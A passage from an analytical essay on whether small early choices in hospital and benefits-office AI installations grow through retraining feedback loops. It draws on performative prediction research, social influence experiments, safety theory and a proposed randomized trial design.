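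Any of these choices could become locked in without the others. The loop could also make a small difference in one of them grow with each retraining. If sensitive dependence occurs anywhere in an AI installation, it is probably in this loop.

The loop isn't always closed. If the vendor never trains on the hospital's records, a difference passes along the chain once and stops. But the loop can close without retraining, for example when a language model reads a patient's old notes before drafting the next one.

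### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google, describes such connections with the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model weighs its inputs against one another, so changing one input can alter the weight of all the rest. Changing the training data or the learning settings can do the same.

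One result is called a correction cascade. Suppose the hospital's software often mistakes calcium deposits for blood, and the hospital adds a small program that lowers the score of any scan with such deposits. If the vendor later fixes the fault, the whole system will get worse, because the added program will keep lowering scores that are now correct and cause the software to miss bleeds.

Sculley and colleagues also warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. The program that estimates stroke risk from an old "head scan normal" entry could be one. They add that slow feedback loops are harder to detect. A loop may be slow when a vendor rarely updates its model.

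The paper draws on engineering experience and doesn't measure how strong these effects are. It gives good reason to expect that a change in one part will affect the others, but the effect could weaken as it spreads.

### Loop gain

Loop gain is the factor that multiplies a difference on each pass through a feedback loop. Suppose two hospitals retrain their software every quarter, and one initially misses a share of the software's errors that is 1 percentage point higher than the other's. If the loop gain is g, the gap after n quarters is gⁿ points. After eight quarters, the gap is about 8.2 points if g is 1.3 and about 0.06 points if g is 0.7.

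The gain of the whole loop is the product of the gains of its links. If four links each pass on 90 percent of a difference, the loop's gain is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A single weak link can keep the loop's gain below one. For example, halving the gain of any one link in a loop with a gain of 1.3 lowers the loop's gain to 0.65.

The gap can't keep growing by a factor of 1.3 each quarter for long. After 18 quarters it would be 112 points, but no hospital can miss more than 100 percent of errors. The factor has to fall as the gap widens, perhaps because few errors are left to miss or because somebody notices the harm.

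Such growth is self-reinforcement rather than chaos if its direction is predictable. For instance, the hospital with the more overloaded reviewers might always end up missing more errors.

### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when repeated retraining removes the effect of the starting model. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it expects to default, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the results.

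They take two versions of a model, retrain each on the data it produced, and compare the gap between them before and after:

gap after ≤ (ε × β/γ) × gap before

The three quantities describe the data and the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors:

- Sensitivity (ε) is how much the data change when the model changes slightly. The measure is the least effort it would take to reshape one set of data into the other, as if moving a pile of earth.
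- Strong convexity (γ) is how sharply the loss curves upward as the model moves away from its best setting. If the loss forms a steep bowl, new data can't move its lowest point far.
- Smoothness (β) limits how quickly the slope of that bowl can change when the model or the data change. A large β means that a small change in the data can tilt the bowl a lot.

If ε is less than γ/β, the factor is below one, and repeated retraining brings every starting model to the same stable model, which doesn't change when retrained on the data it produces. The factor is an upper limit on the loop gain, so the gap may shrink faster than this, and may shrink even when the factor is above one.

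A variation on one of their examples, with invented numbers, shows this happening. Suppose 70 percent of a bank's riskier borrowers would default if its predictions had no effect, 20 points above an average of 50. When the bank predicts more defaults, it charges higher interest, which raises the default rate by a quarter of the gap between the prediction and 50. Measured in points above 50, the retrained model therefore predicts 20 + 0.25 × (the old prediction). A bank that starts at 0 predicts 20, then 25, then 26.3, while a bank that starts at 40 predicts 30, then 27.5, then 26.9. Both approach 26.7, and the gap between them falls from 40 points to 0.6 in three rounds.

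A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. If the bank's safer borrowers respond in the mirror-image way, the model that predicts 40 has the lowest average squared error on its own data, because it pushes the two groups further apart and so makes defaults easier to predict. Retraining would move the bank away from that model, which would leave the riskier borrowers better off.

### When the condition fails

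Retraining can fail to settle if any of the three assumptions doesn't hold. One possible result is that the predictions alternate endlessly. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least one half, and the treatment always works. The next model is trained on data in which these patients stay well, so it predicts low risk and doctors stop treating them. They fall ill, and the model after that predicts illness again.

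When people act on a threshold, a tiny change in a score near the cutoff can change what they do. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example from Wisconsin's public schools. Students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff were much more likely to graduate than those above it, and the likelihood jumped at the cutoff. The convergence theorem assumes that data respond weakly and gradually to a model, so it may not cover a hospital that acts on scores above 0.7.

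Chaos in the strict sense is also possible. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions push outcomes the other way, as when drivers avoid a road that an app expects to be busy. If the models are updated in small enough steps, they converge. If their combined influence is too large for the step size, they become chaotic, even if there is only one model. For some pairs of starting points, the resulting models then repeatedly come close together and separate again. Sensitive dependence can therefore occur in a loop of predictions and data, but this proof requires strong overcorrection, which nobody has shown in a hospital's records.

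Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, found that the problem gets abruptly harder once the factor exceeds one, even slightly. Finding a stable model can then be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't mean that two ordinary hospitals would diverge.

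### How later work weakens the starting model's influence

Later researchers have relaxed the original conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal parameters. This is more realistic, since the prediction affects a patient however the model computes it.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that early differences can fade even when a model strongly influences the data. The outcome must partly reflect something the model doesn't affect, such as whether a patient is actually bleeding. The developer must also add a penalty that shrinks each new model's predictions. If feedback alone would give a gain of 1.3, a penalty that halves the predictions reduces it to 0.65. In the simplest case, the predictions end up in the right order but on the wrong scale, so a hospital would need to reset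 its threshold.

Hardt also shows how to estimate the gain from two successive updates. If the second changes the model 80 percent as much as the first, the gain is about 0.8. The estimate is unreliable if the patients or treatments changed between the updates.

How long a starting language model affects later ones depends heavily on whether the developer keeps old training text. Suppose a tenth of each round's new text comes from people and the rest from the latest model. If the developer trains only on the newest text, the starting model's influence halves in about seven rounds. If the developer keeps all the old text, Hardt's formula implies that each later halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Unlabelled machine-written notes could therefore prolong an early difference for as long as they stay in the training data.

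Averaging successive models can preserve an early difference too. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) recommends leaving the earliest models out of the average.

Randomization works under much weaker conditions. Farina and Perdomo's first paper proves that choosing at random among the models that common learning methods produce is stable however the data change in response, meaning no single model would have done better on the resulting data. Their *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) achieves this with far fewer models. A website could easily adopt the method, but a hospital might struggle to justify choosing at random which model analyzes a patient's scan.

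### Loops that include people

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) presents the theory closest to the hospital's situation. It describes software that learns from decisions people made with its help. Several stable levels of quality are possible, and the first model's quality can determine which one a company reaches.

They then ran an experiment with 1,408 participants, who chose items to pack within a weight limit. Those who saw suggestions worth 72 percent of the best possible value achieved 89.4 percent. Those who saw suggestions worth 92 percent achieved 92.6 percent. The 20-point gap between the models' suggestions shrank to about 3 points in people's answers. If each new model perfectly learned those answers, starting with any model in that range would lead to about 92 percent, although the researchers didn't do this retraining.

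Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that bias grew instead. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sad, but people chose "sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time. New participants who saw the network's answers went from choosing "sad" 50 percent of the time to 56 percent on average and 61 percent by the end, so a 3-point bias grew to between 6 and 11 points after passing through the network once.

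The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on nearly accurate answers with the same 3-point bias, its own bias was also 3 points. When they used random answers with that bias, it chose "sad" every time.

People in the packing task could compare the value of their own solution with the software's, but people judging faces had no such check. This may explain much of the difference, though the tasks differ in other ways. It suggests that a hospital's loop gain will be lower if reviewers can find out whether a flag was right, for instance from a later scan.

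Overall accuracy may not reveal that a feedback loop has a gain above one. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a model on data it has influenced can make it more useful while amplifying its biases.

### One benefits office, two thresholds

*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* describes how software can influence who receives a service, and how the service's records then train the next version of the software. An example of a benefits office, using invented numbers, shows how this could affect a small difference in thresholds.

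The office receives 10,000 claims a quarter, and its software flags those that seem invalid. If a reviewer confirms a flag, payment stops. Reviewers start with the highest-scoring flags and have time to check 1,000. They confirm any others without reading them, and in this example all of those flags are wrong.

In version A of the office, the starting threshold produces 1,000 flags. Version B starts with a slightly lower threshold, gets 1,050 flags, and wrongly stops 50 payments. From the second quarter on, both versions use A's threshold. But B's records now list 50 valid claims as invalid, and the vendor retrains the software on them, so it flags similar claims. If B wrongly stops u payments in one quarter, the number in the next is

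g × u × (1 − u/2,600).

Here g is the loop gain while u is small. The part in brackets slows the growth as the software runs out of similar claims to flag.

| Quarters after the start | Wrongly stopped payments in B, gain 1.3 | Wrongly stopped payments in B, gain 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 81 | 24 |
| 4 | 127 | 11 |
| 8 | 274 | 3 |
| 12 | 446 | 1 |
| 16 | 550 | 0 |

With a gain of 1.3, the number levels off at 600 a quarter. With a gain of 0.7, it falls toward zero, but B still wrongly stops about 160 payments in total.

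B follows the same kind of rule as the chaotic sequence 4x(1−x). If x is u divided by 2,600, the next x is 1.3x(1−x). A rule of the form g·x(1−x) can become chaotic only when g exceeds about 3.57, so each wrongly stopped payment would initially have to cause more than three others in the next quarter. At 1.3 the change is gradual, and anyone who knows that B has more flags than its reviewers can check could predict the direction of the change.

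Version A has no spare capacity, so it is less safe than it looks. A single quarter with 50 extra flags would put it on B's path, so with a gain of 1.3 the starting threshold may only determine when the trouble begins. If B had time for 12 extra checks a quarter from the start, its wrong decisions would decline, but after two years it would need time for about 45 extra checks a quarter.

### Which links researchers have measured

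The example depends on five links, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Link | Evidence | Assumption in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor to settings | Contracts and manuals for particular products | Both versions have the same vendor and options |
| Threshold to flags | Direct tests, such as those of the British police software | A slightly lower threshold adds 50 flags |
| Flags to checking | Experiments on wrong advice, but little on workload | Reviewers confirm every flag beyond 1,000 |
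| Checking to records | A few counts of corrections | Every wrong decision enters the record |
| Records to the next version | Laboratory experiments and simulations | Each wrong decision causes up to 1.3 more |

Researchers tested these links separately, in different fields and with different people, so multiplying their results together wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the gain for any real office.

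The third assumption matters most because it also determines whether the loop increases or reduces the excess. If B's procedure let unread flags lapse instead of confirming them, its records would list those 50 claims as valid, and the retrained software would flag fewer like them. The excess would shrink, although in a real office some invalid claims would get through. Whoever writes the rule for unread flags may therefore influence the outcome more than whoever sets the threshold.

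### What makes differences shrink

An audit reduces the loop gain if it corrects the records before the vendor uses them. If auditors fix 25% of B's wrong decisions each quarter, a gain of 1.3 falls to 0.975, so the number of wrong decisions starts to decline even if auditors don't find them all. An audit that only reports an error rate leaves the gain unchanged. Sühr and colleagues similarly recommend that outside experts verify doctors' diagnoses before a company trains on them.

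The office could also protect some of its data from the software's influence, as Sculley and colleagues suggest. Reviewers might fully check a random sample of claims regardless of their scores. Those decisions would give the vendor training data that the threshold hadn't shaped.

Shared standards help only if they cover the part of the loop that causes the gap. A and B have the same threshold from the second quarter on, so a regulator who inspected only the threshold would find no difference between them. The gap still grows because their records differ. With a gain of 1.3, B lists about 1,000 valid claims as invalid in its first eight quarters.

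Imitation can also reduce differences, since people copy whatever seems to work for others. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical model in which people choose between working alone and using AI, and tend to copy those who do better. When they switch often, their skills stay similar, but the group has more difficulty leaving a state of heavy AI use and little unaided skill. In a simplified version, most people adopt AI only once its basic benefit rises to about 0.93 of the value of fully skilled unaided work, and they go back only once it falls to about 0.33. Imitation could therefore make a group of offices more alike but leave them all unsafe.

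Delegating a fixed share of work to AI can remove the effect of the starting point. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who rely more on AI whenever it outperforms them. This produces two stable levels of skill, as in the invented department that reads scans. If people delegate a fixed share of their work instead, they all end up at the same level of skill, whatever they started with. That level can still be low. With the paper's default rate of skill loss, people who delegate half their work end up with a third of the maximum skill.

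## Testing whether small early differences cause later safety gaps

Most of the evidence that early choices determine later safety comes from accident histories. Their serious weakness is that an investigator can always look back and find some early decision to call decisive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization makes 100 small decisions when it installs an AI system, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of looking careless a few years later. The chance that none looks careless is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Investigators could therefore find at least one such decision in more than 99 percent of these organizations, including those that never have an accident. But they usually search only organizations that had one, so finding a careless-looking decision is very weak evidence that it caused the accident.

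### What Dekker concedes

Dekker accepts much of this. According to *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, the reader's notes on his book, people see drift afterwards or from outside, and those inside can't see it. In *The complexity of failure*, Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) also question whether an investigation can produce the one "true story" of an accident. They treat the belief that it can as an assumption of Newtonian analysis, which they want safety investigators to move beyond.

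This admission weakens the theory as an account of causes. If drift depends on who is telling the story, nobody can use the story of Flight 261 to prove that a decision in 1965 led to a crash in 2000. Researchers can only use it to get ideas about which kinds of early choice to study.

Hindsight is avoidable, though. An outsider can look at an organization before anything goes wrong, and the notes recommend hiring from outside and rotating staff between teams so that someone notices when normal practice has shifted. A hospital could also write down, on the day it installs its software, which choices it expects to affect safety, and in which direction. Checking the list three years later would test predictions made before the result was known.

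Researchers can also compare many histories instead of explaining one, as Durand and Vergne recommended.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that complexity theory belongs in safety engineering. Her *Safety III* (2020) mainly attacks another safety theorist, Erik Hollnagel, and doesn't cite Dekker. But in an appendix she criticizes complexity theory, from which Dekker takes the idea of sensitive dependence.

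Leveson argues that researchers developed complexity theory for natural systems such as the weather, whose parts arrange themselves by laws that nobody fully understands. It may also suit communities that nobody planned. But people design aircraft, aviation rules and company management structures, and because they know the design, they can usually predict how the whole will behave. Leveson therefore calls complexity theory "a poor basis" for improving the safety of such systems, and prefers to treat accidents as failures to control hazards that designers could have analysed from the start. On this view, the hypothetical hospital's thin safety margin was foreseeable, and someone should have asked at the beginning how the staff would learn about a bleed that the software missed.

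Knowing a system's design doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict its behaviour, as the chaotic rule 4x(1−x) illustrates. The rule shows that a designed system could be chaotic, but it doesn't show that any hospital is.

A more practical reply is that organizations don't run entirely as designed. Boeing's design engineers did not know about the manufacturer's longer lubrication interval, and nobody designed the hypothetical hospital's night-time review.

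Leveson largely allows for this. *Safety III* calls for procedures to detect unplanned changes, including changes in the assumptions behind the original design. It also warns that an operator can repeat an unsafe action for a long time without an accident, because the other conditions needed to cause one haven't yet occurred. This warning is close to Dekker's account of drift. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether people could have foreseen where an early choice would lead, and evidence can help settle that.

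### Running history more than once

The best-known attempt to rerun history is the Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people could listen to pop songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported the results in 2006 in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The site offered 48 songs. In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The other eight also saw how many times earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

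The eight groups ended up with different hits. Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the group that couldn't see other people's choices, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The results became more unequal and less predictable in the second experiment, where the website listed songs by popularity instead of arranging them at random.

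This is path dependence rather than chaos, because every song started with zero downloads in every group, so there was no small initial difference to grow. Chance entered with each new listener, as it does with each draw from the Pólya urn. The experiment also supports the hindsight objection. Salganik and colleagues point out that success looks predictable in retrospect to anyone who sees only one group, because the group's members seem to agree about which songs are good.

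van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, asked whether the groups were moving apart or coming together. The reanalysis split each group's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the quality ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. These are the averages over the eight groups:

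| | Earlier half | Later half | Later half if nobody had seen others' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The ranking came to reflect quality more closely in 15 of the 16 groups. Van de Rijt considers the correction nearly complete, but this is truer of the first experiment than the second.

Even leads created by false download counts faded. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the displayed counts partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Van de Rijt found 20 pairs of songs in which this gave the worse song a false lead. All 20 leads shrank in both groups that saw the reversed counts. Among the later listeners, the best song was again ahead of the worst, although in one group only by 75 downloads to 74. Van de Rijt then ran a larger experiment in which people chose between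 two pictures, pieces of music or texts, and the better option eventually won every time.

A worse option can keep its lead only if the share of people who choose it next is at least as large as its share so far. In van de Rijt's example, 95 percent of the first people happen to pick the worse option, but only 55 percent of the next group are influenced to follow them. The third group sees a weaker majority, so an even smaller share picks it.

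### When an early lead does last

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, found early partisan differences that did not fade. They asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They ran the study once as a survey and once as a game, each time with ten separate groups. In eight of the ten groups, people could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement.

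On 13 of the survey's 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one group was less likely to agree in another. The first ten people's opinions on an issue predicted later participants' opinions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and saw no sign that the groups were converging, though they couldn't rule out convergence over a longer run. In the game, a prize for predicting the parties' positions drew people's attention away from earlier answers, and the correlation was only 0.42.

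Macy and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to initial conditions. It is early path dependence under Page's distinctions, because a few chance opinions changed the odds of later outcomes.

They also explain why their result differs from the Music Lab's. Listeners in the Music Lab saw exact download counts, so each person who ignored the crowd slightly weakened the signal to the next listener. The survey showed only which party was ahead, so a dissenting answer didn't change what later participants saw unless it reversed the lead.

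Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, turned this into a condition for lock-in. They compare two quantities:

- The difference in appeal is how much more often people choose the better option when the two are equally popular.
- The marginal majority effect is how much an option's chance of being chosen jumps when it moves from just behind to just ahead.

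Gelastopoulos and colleagues proved that a worse option can lock in whenever taking the lead raises its chance of being chosen by more than the difference in appeal between the two options. In an invented example, when the options are level, 45 percent of people choose the worse one and 55 percent the better one, a difference of 10 points. If taking the lead raises the worse option's chance by 20 points, from 35 to 55 percent, more than half of new people choose it once it is ahead, and its lead can last. If the jump is only 6 points, from 42 to 48 percent, it soon falls behind again. When they reanalysed three sets of experiments, including those by van de Rijt and by Macy, lock-in rarely occurred unless the jump was large enough.

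This could matter when hospitals copy one another's settings. A vendor might tell a new customer that "most hospitals use 0.7", which is the kind of signal that preserved early leads in the survey. If the vendor gave the exact share instead, the signal would weaken as hospitals moved away from 0.7.

Safety is very different from songs and opinions, however, and early mistakes seem likely to last longer in hospital AI installations than in the Music Lab. A worse song lost its lead because people could hear that it was worse. A reviewer who sees only flagged scans can't tell that a threshold misses too many bleeds, so the mistake will probably persist unless someone regularly checks the scans that the software didn't flag.

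### A test for chaos in two projects

In *Learning the Innovation Journey* (1996), Cheng and Van de Ven used mathematical tests to determine whether the series of events in each of two biomedical innovation projects was cyclical, random or chaotic. The teams' actions and their outcomes looked chaotic early in development and orderly toward the end. Events outside the projects looked random throughout.

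If AI installations behave the same way, small differences during the pilot could have large, unpredictable effects, and the arrangement would then settle into a routine. This would be the best support yet for the stronger version of Dekker's claim. The formal model in Koput's *A Chaotic Model of Innovative Search* (1997) also suggests that particular organizational processes can be chaotic for limited periods.

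But this evidence is limited. Cheng and Van de Ven studied only two projects and wrote that other studies would need to confirm the finding. Each project happened once, so they couldn't observe whether two nearly identical starts would diverge. They used tests to infer this from the pattern of events within each project, but chaos is hard to distinguish from chance in a short record. Even if a project began chaotically, its final routine may not have depended on how it began, since many different beginnings might lead to the same routine. Neither the tests nor the model measured safety.

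### Start-ups and their founders' plans

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed real organizations for years. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes how researchers asked the founders of young technology firms in Silicon Valley what employment model they had in mind at the start. The founders' answers differed on why employees would stay, how the firm would select them and how it would coordinate their work. For example, a firm with the "star" model recruits elite people for their potential and gives them a lot of independence, while a firm with the "commitment" model hires people who fit in and relies on family-like loyalty.

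The typical firm was about six years old when Hannan, Baron and colleagues began studying it. They report in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006) that the founder's original model was related to how much administration a firm had by then, while the current chief executive's model was not. Founders described the past from memory and might have adjusted their accounts to fit how the firm turned out. But if they had, the current chief executive's answers should have matched the firm's present state at least as well.

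Among 154 firms, 28 of which failed during the study, those that had changed their founder's model failed at about three times the rate of the others. Replacing the founder with an outside chief executive had no clear effect on failure. Baron and colleagues found that changing the model also led more employees to leave, especially the most senior, and that these departures reduced later revenue growth.

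The study is good evidence of imprinting, and it shows why changing an imprinted arrangement can be disruptive. It provides little evidence about sensitive dependence, because a founder's whole approach to employment is not a tiny difference. The researchers also did not measure safety. For hospitals, the result suggests that moving from a poor arrangement to a better one may itself cause trouble for a while.

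Hannan and colleagues acknowledge that a factor they didn't measure might explain the link with failure. For instance, a firm running out of customers might change how it treats its staff and then fail for lack of customers.

### Careful organizations pick careful defaults

The same difficulty affects any simple comparison of AI installations. An organization that sets its threshold carefully probably also trains its reviewers well, employs enough of them and investigates its mistakes. It will be safer than others even if the threshold makes no difference.

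Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all hospitals are careful. Their reviewers catch 90 percent of the software's errors, and reviewers at the other hospitals catch 70 percent, regardless of the starting threshold. Eighty percent of the careful hospitals test the default threshold and lower it, but only 20 percent of the others do.

| | Hospitals that lowered the threshold | Hospitals that kept the default |
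|---|---|---|
| Share that are careful | 80% | 20% |
| Average share of errors caught | 86% | 74% |

A researcher would see a 12-point gap and might credit the early choice, even though it had no effect. The gap would last for years, because careful hospitals tend to stay careful, so it would look just like lock-in or imprinting.

Researchers can compare hospitals of similar size, budget and staffing, but none of these is a good measure of how careful a hospital is. The bias can also make strict settings look dangerous, because a hospital that has just had a serious accident may choose the strictest ones available while it still has other problems. In the hospital tests of drug-ordering software, it was similarly hard to separate the vendor's effect from that of local configuration.

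A vendor sometimes creates a fairer comparison by accident. If it changes a default setting from 0.7 to 0.6 on 1 March, hospitals that installed the software in February are probably much like those that installed it in April. Researchers could compare safety in the two groups a few years later. The comparison would fail if the vendor also improved the software on the same day, or if some hospitals knew about the change and waited for it.

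### A trial that could settle the question

Random assignment deals with this problem better than any statistical adjustment, because a coin toss doesn't favour careful hospitals. A trial could work as follows:

1. Researchers recruit hospitals that are about to install the same software. In a practice week, they plant errors and record how many the reviewers catch.
2. They randomly assign each hospital a starting threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 and, separately, either junior or senior doctors for night-time review.
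3. After a year, every hospital moves to a threshold of 0.6 and to a rota that mixes junior and senior doctors.
4. The researchers plant errors again just before the move and every six months for two years after it.

All the hospitals have to change in the third step. If those at 0.5 stayed there while the others moved to 0.5, the disruption of changing might cause any later gap, as it may have in the Stanford firms.

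The planted errors must also look the same to reviewers under every threshold in the trial, so a false flag must score above 0.7 and a missed bleed must score below 0.5. Otherwise the researchers would be measuring the effect of the threshold on what reviewers see, instead of how reviewers respond to the same errors.

The rival accounts differ in what they predict once all the hospitals have the same settings:

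| Account | Average gap between hospitals with different starts | Spread among hospitals with the same start |
|---|---|---|
| Early effects fade | Shrinks toward zero | Little change |
| Self-reinforcement | Grows in a predictable direction | May widen |
| Path dependence, as in the urn | Holds | Widens, then settles |
| Lock-in | Holds until someone pays to rebuild staffing and procedures | Little change |
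| Hysteresis | Holds until hospitals go back further than they came | Hospitals gather at two levels |
| Imprinting | Holds until someone reconsiders the old procedures | Little change |
| Sensitive dependence | Has no steady direction | Grows until hospitals that started alike have nothing in common |

Most trials report only the average gap between groups, so they could miss sensitive dependence. No two hospitals start in exactly the same state, so under sensitive dependence those that began at 0.7 would end up as different from one another as from those that began at 0.5. The two groups could then have equal averages even though starting conditions strongly affected outcomes. The researchers would have to check whether hospitals that began at the same value were moving apart.

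A growing spread wouldn't prove chaos either, because bad luck, such as losing two good reviewers, can also make hospitals' results diverge. Although nobody can copy a hospital and run it twice, a vendor can copy its software and training records, change a single label in one copy, retrain both many times, and measure the gap between them. If the gap kept shrinking, retraining alone probably wouldn't cause sensitive dependence, although the people in the loop might still amplify differences.

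Four of the accounts predict that the average gap will hold, so the trial might need another stage to distinguish them. Some hospitals, again chosen at random, could receive money to rebuild their staffing and procedures. A second group could do a cheaper review of their old procedures, and a third could spend a few months with much more checking than the final arrangement requires. Imprinting would be the best explanation if the review closed the gap, and hysteresis would be if only the extra checking did.

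### How large the trial would have to be

Suppose reviewers catch about 75 percent of planted errors on average, the true rate typically varies by 10 points between hospitals, and each round of testing uses 100 planted errors per hospital. With 20 hospitals at each starting threshold, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a lasting gap of about 10 points. Planting 400 errors per hospital would lower the detectable gap only to about 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between hospitals.

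Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 150 hospitals. The practice week could cut this to about 75 if hospitals' early and later scores had a correlation of 0.7. Forty hospitals would be enough to detect a doubling in the spread among them, but too few for the extra stage, which would leave only about a dozen hospitals for each remedy.

The trial would also expose some patients to the worse setting for a year. That seems defensible only if doctors don't know which setting is worse and the trial stays within the range that hospitals already use. Hospitals that volunteer may be more careful than most and correct a bad start sooner, so the trial could understate how long early choices last elsewhere.

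Some studies from 2026 used parts of this design. The Swedish mammography trial randomly assigned women to two ways of dividing the reading but did not later move both groups to the same arrangement. The Norwegian colonoscopy study returned all its doctors to unaided work and measured them again, but had no randomly chosen comparison group. A mammography programme could combine the two designs at fairly low cost by assigning whole clinics to one reading rule or the other for a year, then giving them all the same rule and continuing to count missed cancers.
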